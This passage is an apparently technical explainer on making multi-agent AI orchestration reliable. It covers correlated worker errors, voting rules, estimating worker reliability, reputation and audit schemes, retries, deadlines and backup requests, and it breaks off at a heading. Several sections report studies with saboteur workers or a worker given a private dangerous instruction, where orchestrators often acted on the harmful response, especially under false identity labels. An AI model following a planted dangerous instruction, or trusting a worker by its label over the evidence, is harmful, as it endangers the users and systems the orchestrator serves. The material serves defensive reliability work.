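A second source of information can correct an error that comes from the contract's wording. Suppose the company also has the supplier's invoice for each contract, and the invoice shows the correct amount 90% of the time, whether or not the contract is misleading. The orchestrator compares each invoice with the workers' vote and sends any mismatch to a person who always finds the right amount. The person checks about 23 contracts. Even if a wrong invoice always repeats the workers' mistake on a misleading contract, the chance that all 200 amounts are right rises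 from 0.018 to 0.67. The invoices help, even though they are less reliable than the workers, because their errors don't depend on the contract's wording.

The orchestrator should collect the facts each worker has, not just each worker's conclusion. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew something that pointed to the better one. After discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents voted for the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

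A different method can also help when all the workers have the same evidence. The system by Yang and colleagues compares solutions at the steps where they diverge. When the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it picked the right answer on 65% of school mathematics problems and 82% of harder competition problems. It can't help if every worker makes the same mistake, because there is no divergence to examine. For the contracts, an ordinary program could flag every file that mentions tax more than once, and it wouldn't process the text the way a language model does.

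### Estimating the correlation

To estimate ρ, the company needs some contracts whose amounts it already knows. It has several workers read them, counts how often each worker is wrong and how often each pair is wrong together, and averages the correlation over all pairs. Suppose three workers each misread ten of 200 contracts, and each pair has four of those errors in common. If their errors were independent, each pair would share half an error on average. Then e is 5%, b is 2% and ρ is about 0.37, so the three votes are worth about 1.7 independent votes. A correlation of about 0.71 between scores would produce these numbers, and it implies a floor of 2.5%, or five of the 200 contracts.

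Kohli reports that the effective number of votes stabilizes after about 200 labelled items. But those judges were wrong about a third of the time, so each made roughly 65 errors. A contract reader with a 5% error rate would have to read about 1,300 contracts to make that many errors. If all the workers disagree with a label, the company should check the label first. One of the hardest questions in the Colombian test, for example, had a contradictory option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

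The orchestrator also can't tell from pairs of errors whether contracts mislead every worker or are merely difficult. It's more direct to count how often the vote itself is wrong. If the vote were wrong on 2% of contracts, the chance of seeing no failure in 150 random contracts would be below 5%. A sample of that size can therefore reveal a floor of 2% or more, but it can't show that the job is safe. For a 95% chance that all 200 amounts are right, the floor would have to be below 0.026%, and ruling out a higher one would take nearly 12,000 labelled contracts.

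The company can also use the labelled contracts to choose a voting rule. Hossain and colleagues found that the best rule depends on whether errors are shared by most judges or concentrated in a small group, and they recommend choosing the rule on trusted examples before using it on new data. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds that correlation between errors can change how many votes the orchestrator should require to accept a result.

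### When agreement is a warning

Unanimity is good evidence on some tasks but weak evidence on others. When Liu's four models all agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on a set of mathematics problems, but only 77% of the time on graduate-level science questions. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items they all agreed on. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

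In the contract job, the wrong answer wins 3–0 on the misleading contracts, while more readings settle nearly all the disputed contracts correctly. An orchestrator that escalates only disagreements would therefore miss almost every remaining error.

Too much agreement can suggest shared errors. Three independent readers, each with a reliability of 95%, should all agree on about 171 of the 200 contracts, give or take five. With the misleading contracts, they agree on about 183. The company can make this comparison without knowing any of the 200 amounts, but it needs a reliability figure from earlier tests, because more reliable workers also agree more often.

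An orchestrator should also be suspicious of agreement when the workers lacked the information they needed. Two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test depended on a government resolution that the models had not received, and only one of the 30 answers to those questions was right. Workers may agree on a false answer deliberately, but they can also do so by accident if they guess in the same way.

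The company can have a person read a few of the contracts on which the workers all agreed. If the workers were wrong about four of the 183, checking 20 at random has a 37% chance of finding at least one error. Finding one may be enough, because the company can then search all the contracts for the same wording.

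## Learning which workers are reliable without an answer key

When a person rereads a contract to check whether a unanimous vote was right, the company also learns something about each worker's reliability. After enough of these checks, it can tell which workers' votes deserve more weight. It can also estimate this from the workers' answers alone, but that requires stronger assumptions.

### Planted tasks and random audits

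A planted task is a subtask whose answer the orchestrator already knows, such as a contract that the company settled last year. An audit determines whether a result is correct after the worker returns it, for example by having a person read the contract. Planted tasks are cheaper because the company can reuse them, but a worker that recognises one can take special care over it. If the orchestrator chooses which results to audit at random after they arrive, workers cannot know in advance which ones will be checked.

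If 5% of a worker's results are bad, auditing 60 at random finds at least one bad result with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.95. So 60 clean audits are good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. But a sample of 60 gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If three of the 60 results are wrong, the best estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 14%.

Sarmenta (2001), in *Volunteer Computing*, turns a worker's passed checks into a credibility score, an estimate of the probability that the worker's next result is right. He assumes that at most a fraction f of the workers are saboteurs, that the rest never make mistakes, and that each saboteur returns bad results at a fixed rate s. If a worker fails a check, the orchestrator discards all of that worker's results.

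A saboteur passes k checks with probability (1 − s)^k. If s is high, the checks soon catch it, and if s is low, it does little harm. The worst rate is about 1/(k + 1). Even then, the next result from a worker that has passed k checks is bad with probability below f/((1 − f)ke), where e ≈ 2.718. This bound holds if the orchestrator can ban every saboteur it catches. If saboteurs can return under new names, Sarmenta uses a more cautious estimate:

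credibility = 1 − f/k

With f = 20%, a worker's credibility is 80% before any checks, 96.7% after six and 99.9% after 200.

The orchestrator accepts an answer once it is likely enough to be right, and otherwise gives the subtask to another worker. Suppose workers with credibilities of 96.7% and 99.8% return one answer and a worker with 93.3% returns another. The first answer is right if the first two workers are right and the third is wrong. Comparing the probability of this case with the probabilities of the other possible cases gives the first answer a 99.92% chance of being right.

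Sarmenta simulated 200 workers, a fifth of them saboteurs, and planted one task in ten as a check. His method reached an error rate of one in a million and made the job take about three times as long. Ahead-by-k voting made it take 16 times as long, and waiting for a fixed number of matching answers made it take 32 times as long.

These rules are too strict for language models. An honest contract reader that is 95% reliable has only a 5% chance of passing 60 checks, so the orchestrator would soon ban almost everyone. A worker could also earn credibility honestly and then start cheating, so Sarmenta suggests giving later results less credibility.

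In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta also tried using votes instead of planted tasks as the checks. He reports that the simulated job then took only a little over 2.5 times as long, even though saboteurs could rejoin.

### How much each vote should count

Suppose workers answer a yes-or-no question about each contract, such as whether the stated amount includes tax. On one contract, a worker who is right 90% of the time says yes, and two workers who are each right 60% of the time say no. If the workers err independently and both answers are equally common, the odds for yes are 9 to 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so the single worker is 80% likely to be right.

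Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote can have a weight:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A worker with p = 0.9 has a weight of 2.20. Two workers with p = 0.6 have a combined weight of 0.81, so it would take six such workers to outvote the first. A worker that is right half the time has a weight of zero. One that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so a "yes" from it counts as evidence for "no".

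Using the reliabilities themselves as weights would give the wrong answer here, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 0.9.

### Inferring reliability from agreement

To use these weights, the orchestrator needs to know each worker's reliability. Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate it without knowing the right answers in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They worked with patient records, where observers make errors and the patient's true response may be unknown. Their method starts with a guess at the answers, scores each worker against it, uses the scores to improve the guess, and repeats.

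Suppose workers A, B and C each say whether the amount in each of 20 contracts includes tax. All three agree on 11. A disagrees with the other two on one contract, and B and C each do so on four. If the majority is always right, A has 19 correct answers and B and C have 16 each, so the odds of being right are 19 to 1 for A and 4 to 1 for each of the others. The orchestrator then uses these odds to reconsider each contract.

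| Worker that disagrees | Contracts | Odds that the majority is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 19 × 4 × 4 to 1 | 99.7% |
| A | 1 | 4 × 4 to 19 | 46% |
| B | 4 | 19 × 4 to 4 | 95% |
| C | 4 | 19 × 4 to 4 | 95% |

On the contract where A disagreed with the others, A is now slightly more likely to be right, with a probability of 54%. The orchestrator next scores the workers against these probabilities, so A gets credit for 0.54 of a correct answer on that contract. Over all 20 contracts, A's estimated reliability rises to 95.5%, while B's and C's fall to 77.1%. Using these estimates, A is 65% likely to be right on the disputed contract.

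Further rounds push A towards 100% and the other two towards 75%. The figure for A is overconfident, because 20 contracts can't show that A never makes a mistake.

The example gives each worker a single reliability. The full method uses a table for each worker, with the probability of each reply given each true answer. The table can show that a worker often reports tax where there is none but rarely misses tax that is there. The probability that an answer is right is proportional to how common that answer is, multiplied by each worker's probability of replying as it did if that answer were true.

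*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested Dawid–Skene on 1,500 simulated yes-or-no questions. Five of the 12 simulated workers were good, five were mediocre, and two were usually wrong. Dawid–Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. A simpler weighted vote barely beat the majority vote, and gave identical results to it when each question had three votes.

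The paper attributes this advantage to the full error tables. But each simulated worker was equally accurate on both answers, so the tables could add nothing beyond each worker's overall accuracy. The simpler rule may have done worse because its weights were too similar for one good worker to outvote two poor ones. The tables probably did help in a separate test, where workers missed positives more often than they reported false ones. There, the advantage over majority vote grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points. All the simulated workers made independent errors, which suits the method.

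### Assumptions that fail with AI workers

Dawid–Skene assumes that workers' answers are independent of one another given the true answer. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are copies of one model that always give the same answer and are right 80% of the time. B and C always form the majority, so the method estimates their reliability at 100% and A's at 74%.

It also assumes that all contracts are equally difficult. GLAD, an extension described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), gives each worker an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the probability of a right answer at 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). A worker with α = 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with β = 1.5 and half the time on an item with β = 0.

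Contract amounts can be almost any number, so a table of every possible reply would be impossibly large. *ExeCRE* (2026) handles this problem in the outputs of AI-written programs by reducing them to two classes that preserve the pattern of agreement, without assuming that the most common output is right. The company could similarly record only which workers agreed on each amount.

The tables also need a lot of data. If judges rate summaries from 1 to 5, each judge's table has 25 entries. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, uses five numbers per judge instead. One measures how closely the judge's ratings follow a summary's estimated quality, and the other four measure how generously the judge uses the scale. On 1,600 news summaries, Dawid–Skene's scores correlated at 0.555 with human ratings, compared with 0.521 for a plain average. With only 50 summaries, Dawid–Skene fell to 0.529, barely above the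 plain average's 0.526, while Ahn's method stayed at 0.550.

Ahn can also predict, without human labels, when weighting will help by measuring how unevenly the judges agree with one another. But none of these methods can distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about something else. If most of the judges prefer long summaries, the one that prefers them most consistently will probably get the largest weight.

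A small answer key removes some of these problems. If there are only two workers and they disagree on 10% of the contracts, their answers alone can't show which one is usually wrong. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two language-model classifiers and started the calculation from 400 items that people had labelled.

The company can keep all its workers as a panel of judges and use its few labelled contracts to learn how much to trust each one's verdict. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that this is usually better than using the labels to pick the best judge and drop the others. A weak judge can still contribute if its errors are predictable.

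### A reputation algorithm

The methods above treat the replies as one batch. Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2016), in *Internet Computing*, designed an algorithm for an orchestrator that works in rounds and can change its workers as it learns about them. The orchestrator gives each task to n workers from a pool of N. Some workers always return the right result, some always return a wrong one, and some cheat when they gain from it. Only the last group responds to payments and audits, but the orchestrator scores all three in the same way.

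A worker's reputation is its responsiveness multiplied by its truthfulness. Responsiveness is (replies + 1)/(times chosen + 1), so a worker that answered 36 of 40 requests scores 37/41, or 0.90. Truthfulness depends only on audits, and the paper compares three formulas for it. The table shows the score each formula gives for three possible records.

| Formula | Truthfulness | 20 audits, all right | 20 audits, only the eighth wrong | 100 audits, five wrong, the last three right |
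|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (right + 1)/(audited + 1) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Exponential | ½ to the power of the number wrong | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| BOINC | 0 until ten right in a row, then 1 − 1/streak | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0 |

In each round, the orchestrator does the following:

1. It chooses the n workers with the highest reputations, breaking ties at random, and sends them all the same task.
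2. It waits for a fixed time and updates each worker's responsiveness.
3. With probability p, it audits the replies by doing the task itself. Otherwise, it accepts the answer whose supporters have the highest total truthfulness.
4. After an audit, it updates the workers' truthfulness and the audit probability p.

Each audit changes p by 0.1 × (c − 0.5), where c is the share of the total truthfulness that belonged to workers with wrong answers. An audit that finds no errors lowers p by five percentage points. If workers with 70% of the truthfulness were wrong, p rises by two points. In the simulations, p could not fall below 1%, a level it reaches from 50% after ten audits without errors.

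#### When it stays correct

The algorithm is designed to reach a point after which the orchestrator always accepts the right result while auditing at the minimum rate. This can't be guaranteed if the orchestrator keeps the same workers, because they might all be malicious, and then it would have to audit every round forever. The guarantee also requires at least one non-malicious worker to reply in every round. Otherwise, any round might have no right reply, and the orchestrator could rule out errors only by auditing every round.

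The linear and exponential formulas are sufficient if every worker is either always right or always wrong and at least one honest worker always replies. Suppose that honest worker is in a group with four malicious ones. After four audits, the linear formula gives each malicious worker a score of 1/5. Their total is 0.8, so the honest worker, with a score of 1, outvotes them.

The BOINC formula also works only if fewer than n honest workers are intermittently available. The first workers to pass ten audits keep their places, because everyone else still has a score of zero. If n = 5 and all five places go to honest workers that each reply half the time, the orchestrator gets no reply in one round out of 32, and it never tries the worker that always replies. The algorithm would succeed if those five workers were malicious, because malicious workers never score above zero.

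In simulations with every worker available, the BOINC formula let through almost no wrong results, but it needed at least twice as many audits as the exponential one. The linear formula worked best with a large pool.

The guarantees don't carry over to contract readers, because none of them is always right. Even five independent readers who are each right 95% of the time produce a wrong majority on 0.12% of contracts. The exponential formula is especially unsuitable because, after 200 audits, a reader with ten errors would score about 0.001, compared with 1 for a reader with no record. The linear formula comes closest to measuring reliability.

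### Choosing workers while still learning about them

An orchestrator that always chooses the worker with the best record may never discover a better one. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. One solution, Thompson sampling, chooses each worker with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best, given the evidence so far.

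Suppose reader A has been right in 95 of 100 audits and reader B in 9 of 10. If every level of reliability was equally likely before the audits, B has a 14% chance of being the more reliable reader. Thompson sampling therefore gives B 14% of the next contracts. B's share grows or shrinks with its results, so the orchestrator doesn't waste many contracts on a poor reader.

An orchestrator finds out whether a worker was right only if it audits the result, so each useful trial requires an audit as well as the work itself. Checking whether workers agree takes less effort. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) updates trust in each evaluator according to how far its scores deviate from the others', as a lighter alternative to a full probability model. However, an evaluator can lose trust this way for being right when the others are wrong.

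Model routing is the same problem with workers that differ in price. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research. No model is best at every task, so routers save expensive models for the steps that justify them. Routers from 2025 and 2026 also choose how agents collaborate and which roles they take, and some use the history of earlier runs. A related system from 2025, Trust-or-Escalate, passes a case from a cheap judge to an expensive one when the cheap judge's calibrated confidence is too low.

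#### Scores for each kind of task

Suppose reader A is right on 98% of ordinary contracts but only 60% of contracts with two tax figures, while reader B is right on 94% of both. If one contract in ten has two tax figures, A is right 94.2% of the time overall and B 94%. Giving B the contracts with two tax figures and A the rest raises the average to 97.6%. If each correctly read amount is worth $5, the orchestrator should pay up to $1.70 more per reading for B on the contracts with two tax figures, and nothing extra on the others.

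Ahn cites evidence that a judge's validity changes with the task, the rating scale and the systems it judges, so each new setting needs a few hundred fresh reference items. Narrow categories also need their own reference items, and random audits collect these slowly. Of 60 random audits, only about six would be of contracts with two tax figures.

#### Scores that expire

A score can also go out of date when a provider updates its model. Suppose a reader was right in 190 of 200 audits before the update lowered its reliability to 80%. A score that counts every audit equally would take another 100 audits to fall to 90%. Christoforou and colleagues' algorithm would react even more slowly, because at its minimum rate it audits only one round in 100.

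If the provider announces the update, the company should start a new record and treat the old score as a rough first guess. Running the same 60 planted contracts again would quickly show a change this large, since the reader would misread about 12 of them instead of three. Providers don't always announce changes, so recent audits should count for more than old ones. This makes the score noisier because it depends on fewer audits. If each audit counts 5% less than the next one, the score depends mostly on the last few dozen.

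### How language-model orchestrators judge their sources

An ordinary program can do all of this scoring, but many orchestrators are language models that decide for themselves which workers to believe. Anthropic tested language models as listeners, each making ten to fifteen decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied. It compared the listeners with two simple rules, one that averaged every report and one that ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to the best achievable score than older ones.

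The second rule is easy to program, so if reports overlap and the program can compare them, there is little reason to leave this judgement to a model. The rule would fail if two scouts told the same lie.

In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, the facts that all four agents shared favoured the worse option. For the group to choose the better one, an agent had to recognise that what it alone knew was important, and the others had to believe it over the apparent consensus. Only the Claude Mythos 5 groups usually managed this.

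Telling an orchestrator to be more sceptical might therefore help with the lying scout but also make it dismiss a lone worker that has the decisive fact. Anthropic argues that trust has to depend on the circumstances, as it does in courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. It found that every model understood in the abstract that sources have incentives but didn't reliably act on this unless prompted.

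A reputation score can't solve the hidden-profile problem. If three workers say "no" and one says "yes", and each has a reliability of 0.9, the weighted vote favours "no" by 81 to 1. That calculation doesn't account for the possibility that only the fourth worker has read the annex.

### What a worker's name changes

If an orchestrator has no record for a worker, it may rely on the worker's name. Mao and colleagues tested how much this matters with 1,890 tasks and 16 combinations of an orchestrating model and the software that runs it. Each orchestrator had four workers, one of which had a private instruction that made it dangerous. For example, it might ignore the risk in a program that was described as clearing a cache but deleted too much. The researchers varied whether the orchestrator saw each worker's real identity, a false one or none.

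The orchestrator obtained the dangerous worker's response in 25.9% of tasks when labels truthfully showed which workers belonged to its own model family, and in 74.6% when those labels were reversed. Reversing the labels also increased how often the dangerous response determined what the system did, from 18.1% of tasks to 25.3%. In groups that mixed model families, a worker from the orchestrator's own family received about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than it would have under an even split.

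Even when another worker contradicted the dangerous response, the orchestrators still acted on it in 72% of cases on average. Many tasks produced no contradicting evidence at all, including 48.8% of those where the orchestrator had to consult all four workers. The orchestrator still preferred the dangerous response after 24% of corrections from its own model family, compared with 3.3% of those from a different family.

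The study may overstate the effect of the labels. In the paired examples Mao and colleagues describe, the group of models behind the labels also changed, so some of the difference may come from the models. The tasks were also built around a dangerous worker, so they don't show how much labels matter when the workers are all honest and differ only in reliability.

Mao and colleagues then tested some defences with one orchestrating model, MiniMax-M3. Hiding the workers' identities improved 20 of 24 measurements, but the harm remaining at the end of a run rose slightly in two of the three software systems. Proving that the displayed identities were genuine increased that harm in all three. A dangerous worker can have a genuine identity, and the proof may have made its bad advice more convincing.

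For the contracts, an ordinary program could keep the workers' names and audit records and use them to weight the votes. If a language model has to compare the workers' evidence, the program can identify them to the model only as worker 1, worker 2 and worker 3.

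## Workers that are slow, silent or only sometimes available

Voting and reliability scores only help with replies that arrive. Suppose the orchestrator asks a worker to read contract 63 and hears nothing for a minute. The request or the reply may have been lost, the worker may have crashed, or it may still be reading. The orchestrator can't find out for certain which happened by waiting longer, because neither networks nor language models have a known maximum delay.

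If the subtask is only to read the amount, the cause of the silence doesn't matter, because the orchestrator can pay for another reading. The cause does matter if the subtask is to pay the amount. The orchestrator gets no reply whether the worker crashed just before making the payment or just after, and in the second case a new request would pay the supplier a second time.

### Heartbeats, leases and retries

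A heartbeat is a short message that a worker sends at regular intervals to show it's still running. Some heartbeats get lost, so the orchestrator shouldn't assume a worker has crashed after one miss. If 200 workers each send a heartbeat every ten seconds for an hour and 1% go missing, treating every miss as a crash would cause about 720 false alarms. Waiting for three misses in a row would cause practically none if the losses are independent, but the orchestrator would take half a minute to notice a real crash.

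*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) points out that a program can keep sending heartbeats from one thread while the thread doing the work is blocked. Its specification therefore adds a progress counter, and the server marks an agent as stalled if the counter hasn't risen for a set time during a task. An agent stuck in a loop might still raise the counter. The software in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) responds to the simplest loops by inserting a reminder after five identical tool calls in a row, but an agent that alternates between two useless calls would never trigger it.

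Software can record a stuck worker as finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) reports that OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, marks a conversation as finished when the model replies with text and no tool call. A worker that writes "I can't open this file" would count as finished, even though OpenHands has a separate "stuck" state. The orchestrator can avoid this by closing a subtask only when it receives a result in the required format.

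A lease gives a worker a subtask for a limited time. If the worker doesn't renew the lease before it expires, the subtask returns to the queue for another worker. The orchestrator doesn't have to work out what went wrong. However, an expired lease doesn't stop the first worker, so two workers may do the same subtask. Shorter leases recover lost work sooner but cause more duplication.

When an overloaded service rejects a request, the caller usually waits one second before trying again, then two, then four, adding a random delay each time. Without the random delay, 200 workers rejected at the same time would all retry at once. Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. If an agent, its framework and its network library each make three attempts, one failing request is sent 27 times. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* warns that retries by long-running agents can turn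 a brief capacity limit into a sustained failure, so the orchestrator should cap the total number of retries.

Some requests will fail however long the orchestrator waits before retrying, for example because a contract is too long for the model. The error code should distinguish these failures from overload, but Li, He and colleagues note in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) that hosted models sometimes return the wrong code or an empty error message.

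### How often workers are available

In a study of BOINC cited by Christoforou and colleagues, Heien and colleagues found that only about 5% of machines were available more than 80% of the time, and half were available less than 40% of the time. These figures are at least ten years old, and a machine that is off for most of the day can still meet a deadline of a week.

Model services are available far more of the time. In September 2026, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gave 90-day uptimes of 99.94% for OpenAI's APIs and 99.5% for Anthropic's, or about 1.3 and 10.8 hours of downtime. Interruptions are still common. Anthropic's status page lists incidents on ten of the 15 days from 12 to 26 August 2026. Many were short or affected only some models or features, but a job that runs all day has a fair chance of encountering one.

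Customers may see more failures than the uptime figures suggest. OpenAI cautions that its figures are averages over all models, customer tiers and error types. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, explain that OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes. Up to August 2024, its API had 7,891 minutes of outages, which this rule reduced to 3,340.

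A service that is up can also reject a customer that sends too many requests. Among Datadog's customers, 5% of model calls failed in February 2026 and 2% in March. Rate limits caused 60% of the failures in February and nearly a third in March. At failure rates of 2% to 5%, four to ten of the 200 contract readings would fail on the first attempt.

Retrying after a few seconds can get past a rate limit but not an outage. In Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026), which covers 215 services of many kinds, the median incident lasted about 90 minutes and some lasted days. During an outage, the orchestrator has to pause the job or use another provider.

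Even successful replies vary widely in speed. Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, sent the same request to several hosted models every hour for five days. Llama-3.1-405B, hosted by Together AI, took between 6.5 and 450 seconds, while Gemini-1.5-Pro's times hardly varied. Paying for OpenAI's priority service cut GPT-4o's average from 9.4 to 5.1 seconds and made its times more consistent. These models are old, and the times depend on how busy each provider is, so an orchestrator should measure its own workers' response times.

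### Asking more workers than necessary

If a voting rule needs three replies per contract and some workers won't reply in time, the orchestrator can ask more than three. Suppose each worker replies before the deadline with probability 0.7, independently of the others. With five workers, the chance of at least three replies is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The table extends this to larger groups and to the whole job.

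| Workers asked per contract | Total requests | One contract gets three replies | All 200 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.84 | practically 0 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 0.93 | less than one in a million |
| 7 | 1,400 | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 2,400 | 0.9998 | 0.96 |

Asking in two rounds takes far fewer requests. If the orchestrator asks seven workers about each contract, about six contracts will be short of replies at the deadline. Asking seven more workers about each of those brings the total to about 1,440 requests, and the chance that every contract gets enough replies is then 0.995. The job takes up to two deadlines instead of one.

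All of this depends on workers failing independently. Suppose instead that all the workers share one provider, which is down 5% of the time, and that each worker replies 74% of the time when the provider is up. Each worker is still available about 70% of the time, but adding workers can't raise the chance of getting three replies above 95%.

Using several providers helps only if they don't fail together. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had incidents within a few hours of each other, and Notebookcheck found no confirmed cause. Customers usually can't tell which providers depend on the same data centre.

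### Setting a deadline

The orchestrator can choose a deadline from a record of earlier reply times. Let F(d) be the share of replies that arrive within d seconds. If the orchestrator abandons each request after d seconds and sends a new one, it needs 1/F(d) attempts on average. An attempt lasts for the reply time or for d, whichever is shorter. The expected wait for a reply is therefore

(average of the shorter of the reply time and d) / F(d)

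If 90% of replies take 10 seconds and the rest take 300, the average wait is 39 seconds. If the orchestrator sets a deadline just over 10 seconds and resends any request that misses it, the average wait drops to about 11 seconds, and the job needs 11% more requests.

This works only if the delay doesn't depend on the contract. If the same 20 long contracts take 300 seconds every time, an orchestrator with a 10-second deadline never gets their amounts. Doubling the deadline after each failure solves this problem. The orchestrator spends 310 seconds on five abandoned attempts, and the sixth attempt succeeds because its deadline is 320 seconds.

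Deadlines are harder to set for agents because the length of their work is often unknown until it is done. An agent may find the amount on the first page or have to follow references through six annexes. It may also have to wait for other people's websites, and this waiting took up to 53.7% of the running time in Bian and colleagues' tests. Augustine and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all subtasks take about the same effort and fit into rounds of fixed length.

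Fixed time limits sometimes stop work that is going well. In *CLIMATEAGENT* (2025), a 120-second limit could stop valid programs that had large files to download. In *Goal-Autopilot* (2026), 43 of the 928 unfinished runs hit a 600-second limit while still making progress. Built-in checks stopped nearly all the others by design.

A multiple of the typical time isn't a safe rule either. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) measured how long two programs for running language models took to begin their replies. The 95th-percentile wait (the time within which 95% of replies began) was 1.7 times the median with one program and over 16 times with the other. In *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026), which used long prompts, the 99th percentile was 8 to 95 times the median, depending on the model.

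It is better to give agents a short limit on time without progress and a much longer limit on the whole subtask. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* recommends setting both separately for each agent and, where useful, each type of task. The orchestrator should also let a few slow requests run past the limit and record how long they take. Otherwise, it will record only the replies that met the limit, and the limit will seem long enough even if it is too short.

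### Backup copies and delayed second requests

A job that needs every reply has to wait for the slowest reply. In *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale*, Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026) timed a tutoring system that runs three agents in parallel. With ten users on the standard service, each agent had a median time of about three seconds, but the median time for all three to finish was four seconds.

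The same arithmetic applies to waiting for 200 replies as to getting 200 amounts correct. If reply times are independent, there is an even chance that all 200 replies arrive within d seconds when each one has a 99.65% chance of doing so. The median wait for the whole job is therefore the 99.65th percentile of the time for a single reply, so a few very slow replies affect it more than the average reply time does.

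Dean and Ghemawat (2004) describe how *MapReduce*, Google's system for processing data on many machines, handles slow workers. When a job is nearly finished, the master starts a backup copy of every task still running and accepts whichever copy finishes first. Without backup copies, a large sorting job took 44% longer. A job with spare machines from the start can copy every task immediately. Behrouzi-Far and Soljanin (2020), in *Efficient Replication for Straggler Mitigation in Distributed Computing*, prove that, for many patterns of delay, the average completion time is shortest when each separate batch of tasks goes to the same number of workers.

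*The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) recommends sending a second request only when the first has taken longer than, say, 95% of requests normally do. This adds about 5% to the load. A Google test read 1,000 values spread over 100 servers and sent a second request whenever the first had not been answered within 10 milliseconds. The 99.9th-percentile time to read all the values fell from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds, with only 2% more requests.

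In the contract job, suppose 95% of replies arrive within 20 seconds and the rest take several minutes. The chance that all 200 arrive within 20 seconds is almost zero. If the orchestrator sends a second request for each missing contract at 20 seconds, about ten in total, the chance that it has every amount by 40 seconds is 0.61. If it sends a third request at 40 seconds for any contract still missing, the chance that it has them all by 60 seconds is 0.975.

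The second request should preferably go to a different provider, because slow replies tend to occur close together in time. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), an experiment on AI-written programs, three of more than 600 runs timed out. All three were in one slow period, when neighbouring runs took 2.2 times as long as usual.

### Coded computation

For some calculations, an orchestrator can recover a missing result from the others without duplicating every task. Suppose it needs to multiply the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the column (5, 6). One worker takes the first row and gets 17, and another takes the second and gets 39. A third takes the sum of the two rows, (4, 6), and gets 56. Any two of these replies are enough to work out the third, so if the second worker doesn't reply, the orchestrator calculates 56 − 17 = 39.

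The orchestrator can split a matrix product into k parts and give n workers different weighted sums of the parts, chosen so that any k replies are enough to compute the answer. Together, the workers do n/k times the original work. Extra replies can be used to check for errors. For example, with two parts and three workers, the first two workers can each take one part and the third can take their sum. If all three reply and the first two results don't add up to the third, at least one is wrong.

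This works because matrix multiplication is linear, so the result for a sum of inputs is the sum of their results. Adding the rows first gives the third worker a task no larger than the others'. But the company can't combine two contracts into one that states the sum of their amounts and is as quick to read as either of them. Summaries, searches and other open-ended tasks can't be combined this way either, so the orchestrator has to rely on copies for them.

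### Replies that come too late or too early

A late reply may be correct only for an old version of a contract. Suppose a worker starts reading contract 63, the company uploads an amendment that raises the amount from 84,000 to 90,000, and the worker then replies "84,000". Each reply should include the version of the file the worker read, so that the orchestrator can reject the reply if there is a newer version. If the orchestrator has already used the old amount, the task graph shows which later results it needs to redo.

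A worker whose lease has expired may also overwrite the work of its replacement. To prevent this, the orchestrator can number the leases. Once the orchestrator has issued lease 2 for contract 63, the file store rejects any change that carries lease number 1.

Using only the early replies can bias the results, because easy subtasks tend to finish first. Suppose 180 short contracts average 20,000 and 20 long ones average 200,000. If only the short ones are done by the deadline and the orchestrator uses their average to estimate the total for all 200, it gets 4 million instead of 7.6 million. Reliability measurements that leave out unfinished work have the same bias. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which tested agents whose tools sometimes failed to reply, counted a run that reached its time limit as a failure.

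Careless workers may also reply first because they skip part of the work. Suppose half the workers are careful and right 95% of the time, while the other half are careless, faster and right 60% of the time. A single reply from a random worker is right 77.5% of the time. If the orchestrator asks two random workers and takes the first reply, that reply comes from a careless worker 75% of the time, so it is right only 68.75% of the time. Backup copies of a task are therefore safest when the workers are equally reliable or when a checker tests the result. When the orchestrator takes a vote, it should count every reply received by the deadline, not just the first three.

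### Repeat-safe actions and checkpoints

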